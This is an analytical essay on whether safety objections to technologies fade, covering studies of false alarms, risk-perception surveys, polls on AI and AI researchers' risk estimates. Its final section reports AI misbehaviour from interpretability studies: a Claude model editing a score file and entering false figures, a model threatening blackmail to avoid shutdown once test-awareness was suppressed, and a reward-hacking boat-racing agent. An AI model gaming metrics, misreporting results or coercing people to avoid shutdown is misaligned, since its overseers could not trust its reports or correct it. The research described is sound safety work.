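Leaded petrol, recombinant DNA and the C language are well-documented cases, but someone could pick three others to suggest that objections always fade, or that they never do. A few researchers have instead examined many warnings at once, mostly about health.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of American alarms about technology. His team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology worried part of the public, and it studied 45 of them in detail. The team wanted a representative set but chose it without a strict rule. It left out routine accidents and dangers at work.

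In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur checked whether 31 of these warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, were right. He could draw on 30 to 50 years of later research into hazards such as DDT, fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to a review of the same title in *Resources* magazine.

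That makes 58% valid. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether most warnings of this kind were right.

Mazur also looked for clues that a newspaper reader could have used at the time. The best clue was a reputable scientific source. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own, rather than among news of other hazards. The volume of news coverage did not predict whether a warning was true, and warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were just as likely to be true as others. A fall in coverage may therefore also be a poor sign that a warning was wrong, although Mazur compared only warnings that had made the news.

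DDT does not fit these clues well. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide a national issue in 1962, wrote as a journalist, not as a research scientist. Her readers had also recently heard a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true warning about the drug thalidomide. Mazur's clues describe the 31 cases he studied, and testing how well the clues predict would require a new set of warnings.

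### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often argue that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases of this and accepted four as real.

Their strict definition of a needless regulation had two conditions, which Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter on the same work. First, a regulator must have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, but not just by paying for more research. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted cases that didn't meet both conditions into five other groups.

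| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

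Two of the four accepted cases have little to do with the design of a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to return and ruin the harvest. In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

The other two were objections to a product or process, and they ended differently. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products containing it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people, which gave the government reason to drop the label. Evidence had less effect on public opinion of food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated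 food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization judged food irradiated at moderate doses safe in 1981, and American regulators began to allow more uses soon afterwards, but many shoppers still did not want irradiated food.

The rate of false alarms is the share of all precautionary regulations that were needless. Four out of 88, about 5%, does not measure this rate, because Hansen and colleagues did not count all precautionary regulations. They started from complaints, most of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a similar problem in medicine. A disease is far more common among people who come to a clinic with its symptoms than among the general public, so a doctor who used the clinic's patients to estimate how common it is among the public would get the wrong answer, however accurate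 the test.

The strict definition also puts some mistaken warnings in other groups. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case did not count because no government had restricted the vaccine. Some of the 32 uncertain risks may also turn out not to exist. If none existed and regulators had acted on all of them, the number of needless regulations would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Safety is hard to prove. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

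Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study also classified risks as real too readily. In some cases, he wrote, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of causation. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that few of the 88 were needless regulations.

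They also disagree with Mazur about seven alleged false alarms from his book. They accept none of them as false alarms, and they class two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. If Mazur had judged those two warnings valid, his total would have been 20 out of 31, or 65%. Researchers can still disagree about whether a warning was valid several decades after it was made.

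Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless regulation is misplaced. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that critics looking for examples of needless regulation chose many doubtful ones.

### Technologies that objections held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

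- Geoengineering means altering the climate on purpose, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The review puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it.
- Nuclear power spread around the world from the 1950s, but some countries banned it or regulated it heavily.
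- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. The first such trial of a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

The review suggests some reasons why objections can last. Regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but rarely if they refuse something useful. Opponents also keep citing memorable disasters, such as Fukushima, for decades. A successful objection can also keep people from gathering the evidence that might answer it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but this is partly because opposition has prevented even small ones. Cowan described the same problem for unused reactor designs.

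AI Impacts warns that parts of the review are speculative. It is also unclear who would have earned the trillions, so the temptation may have been weaker than the totals imply. Heninger chose cases where people held back, so the review can show how objections succeeded in those cases but not how often they succeed.

It is uncertain how much safety objections slowed nuclear power in the United States. AI Impacts blames regulation and public opposition for the slowdown, and states that safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Hansen and Tickner put more weight on the economy. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected.

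Nuclear power is also the only one of the three with a dominant design. Geoengineering and challenge trials never became normal practice, so objections to them succeeded early, when Arthur's model of competing technologies predicts objections have the most effect. Objections to nuclear power may have reduced the number of plants, but the utilities that still built them mostly stayed with the light-water reactor.

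### How selection changes the answer

The share of correct warnings in a collection depends on how they got there. Let v be the share of all warnings that are right, a the chance that a right warning enters the collection, and b the chance that a wrong one does. Then:

share of right warnings in the collection = va / [va + (1 − v)b]

The share of right warnings in a sample matches the share among all warnings only if right and wrong warnings were equally likely to be included. Lawless took his cases from the popular press, and nobody knows whether editors were more likely to print right warnings or wrong ones. Mazur's 58% would imply that 41% of all warnings were right if editors were twice as likely to print right ones, and 73% if they were twice as likely to print wrong ones. This uncertainty is about as large as the sampling error and adds to it.

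Relying on the press also excludes warnings that never became news. A reviewer of Mazur's book for *Choice* noted that there was no comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true. Many dormant objections would be of this kind.

Lists compiled by critics of regulation should contain too few correct warnings, because the critics chose alarms they thought false, which makes b larger than a. Lists of ignored warnings have the opposite problem. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained only neglected warnings that proved right, so b was zero and the share of right warnings would have been 100% whatever the true value of v. The editors had tried to correct for this by inviting industry to submit cases of unnecessary precaution, but Hansen and Tickner report that no suitable examples emerged.

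Mazur and Hansen's team both examined whether warnings were right, and AI Impacts examined whether people pursued a technology. None of them followed a set of objections over time to see which ones people kept raising, so better sampling alone would not show whether objections fade.

*Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) describes the American protests of the 1950s against radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests. The protests ended abruptly in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and many of the activists turned to the Vietnam War. The treaty removed the main source of the fallout but did not settle whether small doses of radiation were dangerous. Worry about small doses faded too, then returned in the late 1960s with the protests against nuclear power stations.

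American medical and dental associations endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water by 1951, before a planned ten-year experiment had finished. Mazur thinks the evidence at the time would not have been enough to win approval in 1996. Many commentators dismissed the opponents as cranks, although some of the opponents were respectable scientists. A more satisfying case for safety became possible only by the 1990s. A study that recorded only the final verdict would count the objection as a false alarm, even though it had been reasonable for years.

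### A study that could measure fading

To measure whether objections fade, researchers would need to sample objections made before anyone knew which design would win or who was right. Minutes of expert committees, transcripts of hearings and letters to engineering journals would be better sources than newspapers, because they include disputes that never reached the public. Memos released in lawsuits would bring back the bias, since people usually sue after something has gone wrong. The researchers would take every objection from the chosen sources within a set period, or a random sample, including objections to designs that later lost.

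They would then return to each objection at fixed intervals, perhaps every five years for 40 years, and record:

- how widely people had adopted the design, measured by its share of new sales
- how many people still gave the objection as a reason to reject the design, as opposed to a fault to repair
- whether anyone had published a test of the objection, and what the test had found
- whether the design still had the feature that critics had objected to

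Leaded petrol, for instance, would have appeared in round after round as widely used, almost unopposed, never properly tested and unchanged. Coders should see only documents dated no later than the round they are coding, so that a later disaster can't influence their judgement.

The main result would be a dormancy rate. For each interval, the researchers would calculate what share of the unanswered objections that people were still voicing at the start had gone dormant by the end. They could compare the rates before and after a design became dominant.

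A study would need about 200 objections in each group to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 10%, by the usual statistical standards. Lawless's team found only a little over 200 episodes in about 30 years of national news, so the study would have to cover many industries and probably several countries.

Losing designs would provide a useful comparison only while companies still sold them, since people also stop objecting to a machine that nobody makes. Cause and effect would still be hard to separate, as a design may win partly because the objections to it were weak. Martin Bauer, who has written on resistance to new technology, describes a circular process in which public reactions and the technology change each other. The researchers would therefore have to record the order of events within each interval as well as the position at the end.

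These studies would also have to keep tracking objections after people stopped raising them. A study that stopped at the first lull would have recorded the worry about low-level radiation as over in the mid-1960s, a few years before it came back.

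## Surveys and experiments on familiarity and concern

Mazur and Hansen's team used public statements by critics and regulators. To learn whether people worry less about a technology once they are used to it, researchers have to ask them or watch what they choose. Psychologists began doing this in the 1970s with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. More recently, researchers have asked the public and the people who build AI about it.

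### What makes a hazard seem risky

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study of why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. They had people judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, and rate each one from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people run the risk by choice
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
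- whether an accident is likely to be fatal
- whether those exposed know about the danger
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- whether scientists understand it
- whether those exposed can control it
- whether it is new or old

*Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) reports how four groups of Americans ranked 30 items by perceived risk, with 1 being the riskiest.

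| | Experts | Club members | Students | League of Women Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| X-rays | 7 | 24 | 17 | 22 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

The experts' judgements of risk closely followed estimates of each hazard's annual deaths. The other groups could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements depended more on other qualities, such as whether a hazard might threaten future generations.

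Many of the ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who see a hazard as voluntary also tend to see it as controllable. In a later study of 81 hazards, factor analysis, a statistical technique for combining overlapping scales, reduced such ratings to two main factors. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if people feel that they can't control it, it could kill many at once, and its risks and benefits are unfairly shared. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Nuclear power was near the top for dread, and genetic engineering was near the top for unknown risk.

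Dread mattered more than unknown risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Getting used to a technology should mainly reduce its score for unknown risk, so it might leave most of the fear in place. All three groups of laypeople ranked cars, handguns and cigarettes among the five riskiest items, even though these were already familiar. X-rays ranked much lower than nuclear power, although both involve radiation. But most people encounter X-rays as patients, so the difference may be due as much to trust in doctors as to familiarity.

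These studies compared different hazards at one time. Even if people fear old hazards less than new ones, their fear of any particular hazard may not have declined, because society may have abandoned the most frightening technologies while they were still new.

Slovic and Weber also argue that familiarity affects how people interpret an accident. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear waste store or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause great alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. If so, accidents should alarm the public less as a technology becomes ordinary. Three Mile Island complicates this prediction, because the accident there provoked an enormous reaction even though light-water reactors had been standard for more than a decade. People who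 live near a reactor can still find the design unfamiliar long after the companies that buy it have got used to it.

### Answers that move during the interview

To measure a decline in concern, researchers have to ask the same question at different times, but the answers can change for reasons unrelated to the technology. Dancker Daamen and Ivo van der Lans demonstrated this in a chapter of Bauer's *Resistance to new technology* (1995). Interviewers asked 197 people in the Dutch city of Leiden whether the advantages of new technology in general were larger or smaller than its disadvantages, on a scale from −3 to +3. They then asked about nine areas, including nuclear energy, genetic engineering, computers and weapons, and repeated the first question word for word.

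The average answer rose from 1.41 to 1.63 during the interview. Of the people who changed their answer, 72% moved towards their own average opinion of the nine areas. The correlation between that average and the general opinion rose from 0.16 to 0.51. At the start, most people were probably thinking of computers and automation, and the questions in between reminded them of other things. People who followed technology closely were no more consistent than anyone else.

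The effect also appeared in a survey of 1,065 people about nuclear power, a much more definite subject. The researchers asked for people's general opinion three weeks before the main interview and again during it, right after questions about nuclear power's advantages and disadvantages. People again adjusted their general opinion to fit the answers they had just given.

A change of 0.22 on a seven-point scale is small, but so are many of the changes that pollsters report as trends. If a pollster asks about AI after questions on medicine one year and after questions on fraud the next, concern may seem to rise even if nobody has changed their mind. Daamen and van der Lans advise researchers who study trends to keep the whole questionnaire the same, including the question order.

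### Learning the odds by trying

For *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of the odds. The others had to discover the odds for themselves by clicking two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each click showed one random outcome of the gamble behind that button, and these students could click as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

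| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
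| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice most like a decision about safety was between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% risked the larger loss, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes instead. Each percentage is rough because only 25 students faced each choice in each form. But all six differences are in the direction expected if people who learn by sampling give rare outcomes less weight.

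One reason is that the students stopped early, typically after about 15 clicks, or roughly seven per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss. The students also relied more on their latest draws than on earlier ones.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much factors other than small samples contribute to this effect. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students had responded sensibly to unrepresentative samples. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices from such experiments. It found that small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even when sampling error was almost eliminated. On either account, many people who have not experienced a rare danger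 will act as if it were less likely than it is.

Users' own experience could make a safety objection fade without anyone refuting it. Suppose a product seriously injures its user once in 10,000 uses, and a million people each use it 1,000 times. About 905,000 of them will never be hurt, so the critics' warnings will seem exaggerated to them. Unlike the normalisation of deviance, this process doesn't require anyone to explain away a warning sign, because most users never see one.

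The news would probably cover the other 95,000 people, however, and the students in the experiment had no news reports to learn from. Real users learn from both experience and description. The same research suggests that concern may return quickly after an accident, because people rely on recent events. Some dangers can't be sampled at all. A thousand useful conversations with a chatbot may be reassuring, but they are almost no evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system.

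### American opinion as chatbots spread

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports the share of adults who use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022.

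| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023, when most Americans had heard of chatbots but few had tried one. It then stayed almost level while the share using ChatGPT more than doubled. Pew changed the wording of its concern question after 2021, but the new wording produced nearly the same result in 2022, so it can't explain the jump. (The question about ChatGPT also changed slightly in 2026.)

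We can't tell from the national figure how using AI affects an individual's concern. If familiarity alone reduced concern, the figure should have fallen after 2023, but other influences could have offset that effect. Suppose one in five of the people who took up ChatGPT between 2023 and 2026 stopped being more concerned than excited. The share of users grew by 26 points, so this would reduce national concern by about 5 points. If alarming news made another 5% of adults more concerned than excited, the total would stay the same.

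Pew's question also doesn't distinguish between kinds of concern. In 2024, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the figure was 71%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% also thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Neither concern is a safety objection as defined here. Fear of accidents could have declined since 2023 while fear of unemployment replaced it.

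*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. With figures this high, at least some people probably find chatbots helpful and still think AI is likely to destroy humanity. A single poll can't show whether that fear is growing or fading.

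The pattern looks similar internationally. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. On average, 39% agreed in the results it published in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. The list of countries changed a little each time, and people could be nervous about a product for many reasons. Concern also varies widely between countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that people in many of 24 other countries are less concerned than Americans.

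### Users, non-users and experts

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would not by itself show whether familiarity reduces concern, because people choose whether to use it. If users were less worried, that might be because worried people had avoided AI.

Comparing age groups is an indirect way to test whether using AI reduces concern about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that young adults' concern has been rising. This makes it hard to argue that use calms people very much, but it doesn't refute the idea. Young people may worry more because they have more of their careers ahead of them, and the worried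 ones may not be the ones using chatbots.

AI experts are the most familiar with the technology. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy, Gottfried and colleagues, 2025) found that 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Some of this difference must come from who chooses the career, since few people who find a technology alarming spend years learning to build it, although some do so to make it safer.

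Following the same people over time would avoid some of these problems. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check whether individuals became less concerned after they began using chatbots, but its trend figures compare only national totals. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that repeatedly surveys experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about how quickly AI will improve. A panel that asked about accidents and loss of control would come closer to measuring whether objections fade. Even then, something else might have changed a person's mind around the time they started using AI. An experiment could address this by paying a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for several months and comparing them with the other half.

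### AI researchers on the worst outcomes

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all the questions have stayed the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The surveys began soon after neural networks came to dominate the field, and continued as transformers and then chatbots became standard.

In one question, researchers imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017), 2022 (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*) and 2023.

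Since 2022 the surveys have also included a question about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

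The median doubled between the last two surveys, but opinion changed much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In December 2024 the figure was 51% with the versions combined, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey.

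Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in December 2024 a quarter of them put the chance of doom at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Concern was therefore common among researchers, but not a consensus.

The surveys show no sign that AI researchers' concern faded as the design became standard. But the questions are about future systems, and most versions don't specify how the harm would happen. A researcher might answer 10% because of a fault in neural networks or because a government might misuse them. One version is closer to a safety objection because it is about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to that version was already 10% in 2023.

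The wording of a question affects researchers' answers, as it did those of the people of Leiden. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2042, but put the same chance on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts mentions another survey in which the median answer to a similar question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%, not 5%.

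For the same reason, results from different expert surveys can't be combined into a trend. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

### Who answers the surveys

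About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not take part. If about half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think the error is much smaller. The invitation for the 2023 survey described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of very advanced AI gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group, so that median can't be explained by worried people being more likely to take part.

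Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%.

The pool of researchers also changed across the four surveys, which complicates comparisons. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals afterwards. Answers on extinction hardly changed when it widened the pool. But the field has also grown very quickly, and many of those who replied in 2024 were probably students or in other jobs in 2016. So the median could have stayed at 5% even if early critics became calmer or left, because newcomers who were more worried offset the change.

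Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. Including more company staff might therefore raise the estimates of extreme risk. But company staff also have money and careers at stake, and 25 interviews are too few to establish which way their under-representation biases the results.

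Researchers have become more supportive of safety research. In the 2016 survey, 47% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% did in a later survey, which defined safety broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. This increase fits the view that the field has absorbed the objections at least as well as the view that they persist, since a researcher can want more work on a design's faults and still be happy to build it.

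Wanting to slow development is closer to an objection. In 2023, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. By November 2026, a new survey had found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded or which researchers were surveyed, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if working with the standard design had settled their doubts.

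## What became of the objections to neural networks and language models

Surveys measure how worried AI researchers are overall, but not what happened to any particular objection. To find that out, one has to compare what critics first wrote with what researchers later did about it. Three of the main objections to the standard AI design have a long enough record for this: that nobody can read a network's learned workings, that developers train it on a stand-in for what they want, and that they run it as an agent. (Tests of deployed systems are a better guide to the fourth, about manipulated inputs.)

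### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should stop relying on models that nobody can understand. Rudin counted a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Many researchers had responded by building a simpler model that imitated the black box and offering the imitation as an explanation.

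Rudin thought this made things worse. If the imitation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, but if it matched 90% of the time, one explanation in ten would be wrong, and a judge could not tell which. Even a close match can mislead. Suppose a model uses a prisoner's age and criminal record to predict whether the police will arrest them again. Both facts are correlated with race in American data, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions using race and report that race was the reason, although the original never used it. Another popular method highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In one example, the highlighted areas were nearly the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so they could not explain why the network chose either.

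The recommended alternative was a model simple enough to read. American courts widely used a secret model called COMPAS, which needed more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Rudin had also helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by 1% at most there, but engineers who could read the results found mistakes in the data, and correcting those helped much more than changing the algorithm.

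Black-box models spread anyway, for reasons consistent with Arthur's and Hughes's accounts. Companies could not charge much for a model made of three rules, universities were training students in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and the standard software offered little help to anyone who wanted a readable model.

The argument is strongest for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. A court, for example, can replace COMPAS with three rules and lose nothing. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in recognising images, though she thought researchers could still make such networks partly readable. Language models are a harder case because nobody has a readable program that writes prose or software as well as they do, so a company that switched to one would lose most of its product.

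### What researchers can now read

Interpretability researchers took another approach and studied the network itself. They had several tools by 2026. A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, but the network may not use that information. A sparse dictionary breaks the activity into many separate patterns, which someone has to interpret. Other methods have a language model describe the activity in sentences, but the model may make things up.

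In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each position in the text, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates, and the last version of the list determines which word comes next. The lens estimates how a small change to the list at an early layer would affect the last layer, at the same position or a later one:

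J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is any position from t onwards. The researchers averaged over 1,000 passages so that J would capture what a pattern usually leads to, rather than its effect in one passage. To read the model at layer ℓ, they multiply the current numbers at that layer by J(ℓ) and apply the model's final step, which turns numbers into words. The result is a ranked list of words that those numbers make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

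Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8 without writing "spider", but the word appears on the list partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model output 6. This partly addresses Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations. An imitation can give the right output for the wrong reason, but here changing the supposed reason changed the output to match.

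Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several safety uses for reading words from a model's internal patterns. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" was among the words read from the model as it typed the false figures. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an e-mail assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" were among the words read from it before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it sometimes did threaten blackmail, so the original result was less reassuring than it had seemed.

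Researchers still cannot interpret most of the network. According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens can detect make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and nobody knows what determines which concepts appear among them. The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Much of what the model does also does not depend on these patterns. Researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A harmful habit that training had made equally automatic might not appear in the lens's output.

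The evidence also comes mainly from a company studying its own product. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* complains that the paper will probably never be peer reviewed and that experiments on language models are very hard to control. It mainly criticizes the comparison with human consciousness, which matters less here. However, Neel Nanda, who leads a rival team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

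Developers of language models have turned the opacity objection from a reason to choose a different kind of model into a research programme on the existing kind. That research has made real progress but is not close to answering the objection. For bail, parole and similar decisions, the objection persists because a readable alternative exists and critics still want people to use it.

### Training on a stand-in

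The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell turned this into a criticism of his whole field in *Human Compatible* (2019). Under what he called the standard model of AI, engineers specify an objective and build a machine to achieve it. If they leave out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. OpenAI had published a harmless example in 2016. It trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points, and the program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

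Russell wanted to replace the fixed objective with a machine that knows it is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. He and his colleagues showed with a simple game why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
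- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and lets an owner who knows the true value decide, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner. This advantage comes entirely from its uncertainty, since a robot that was sure the action was worth 10 would gain nothing by asking. The advantage also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so a robot that expects the owner to be wrong more than 40% of the time will prefer to act without permission.

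Developers adopted part of this idea. In 2017 they began training models on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that nobody had to write the objective down. But usually a second network learns to predict those choices, and developers train the model to score highly on its predictions. Like a written objective, the scores are a stand-in for what people want, and developers train the model as if the scores were correct, which is what Russell had objected to.

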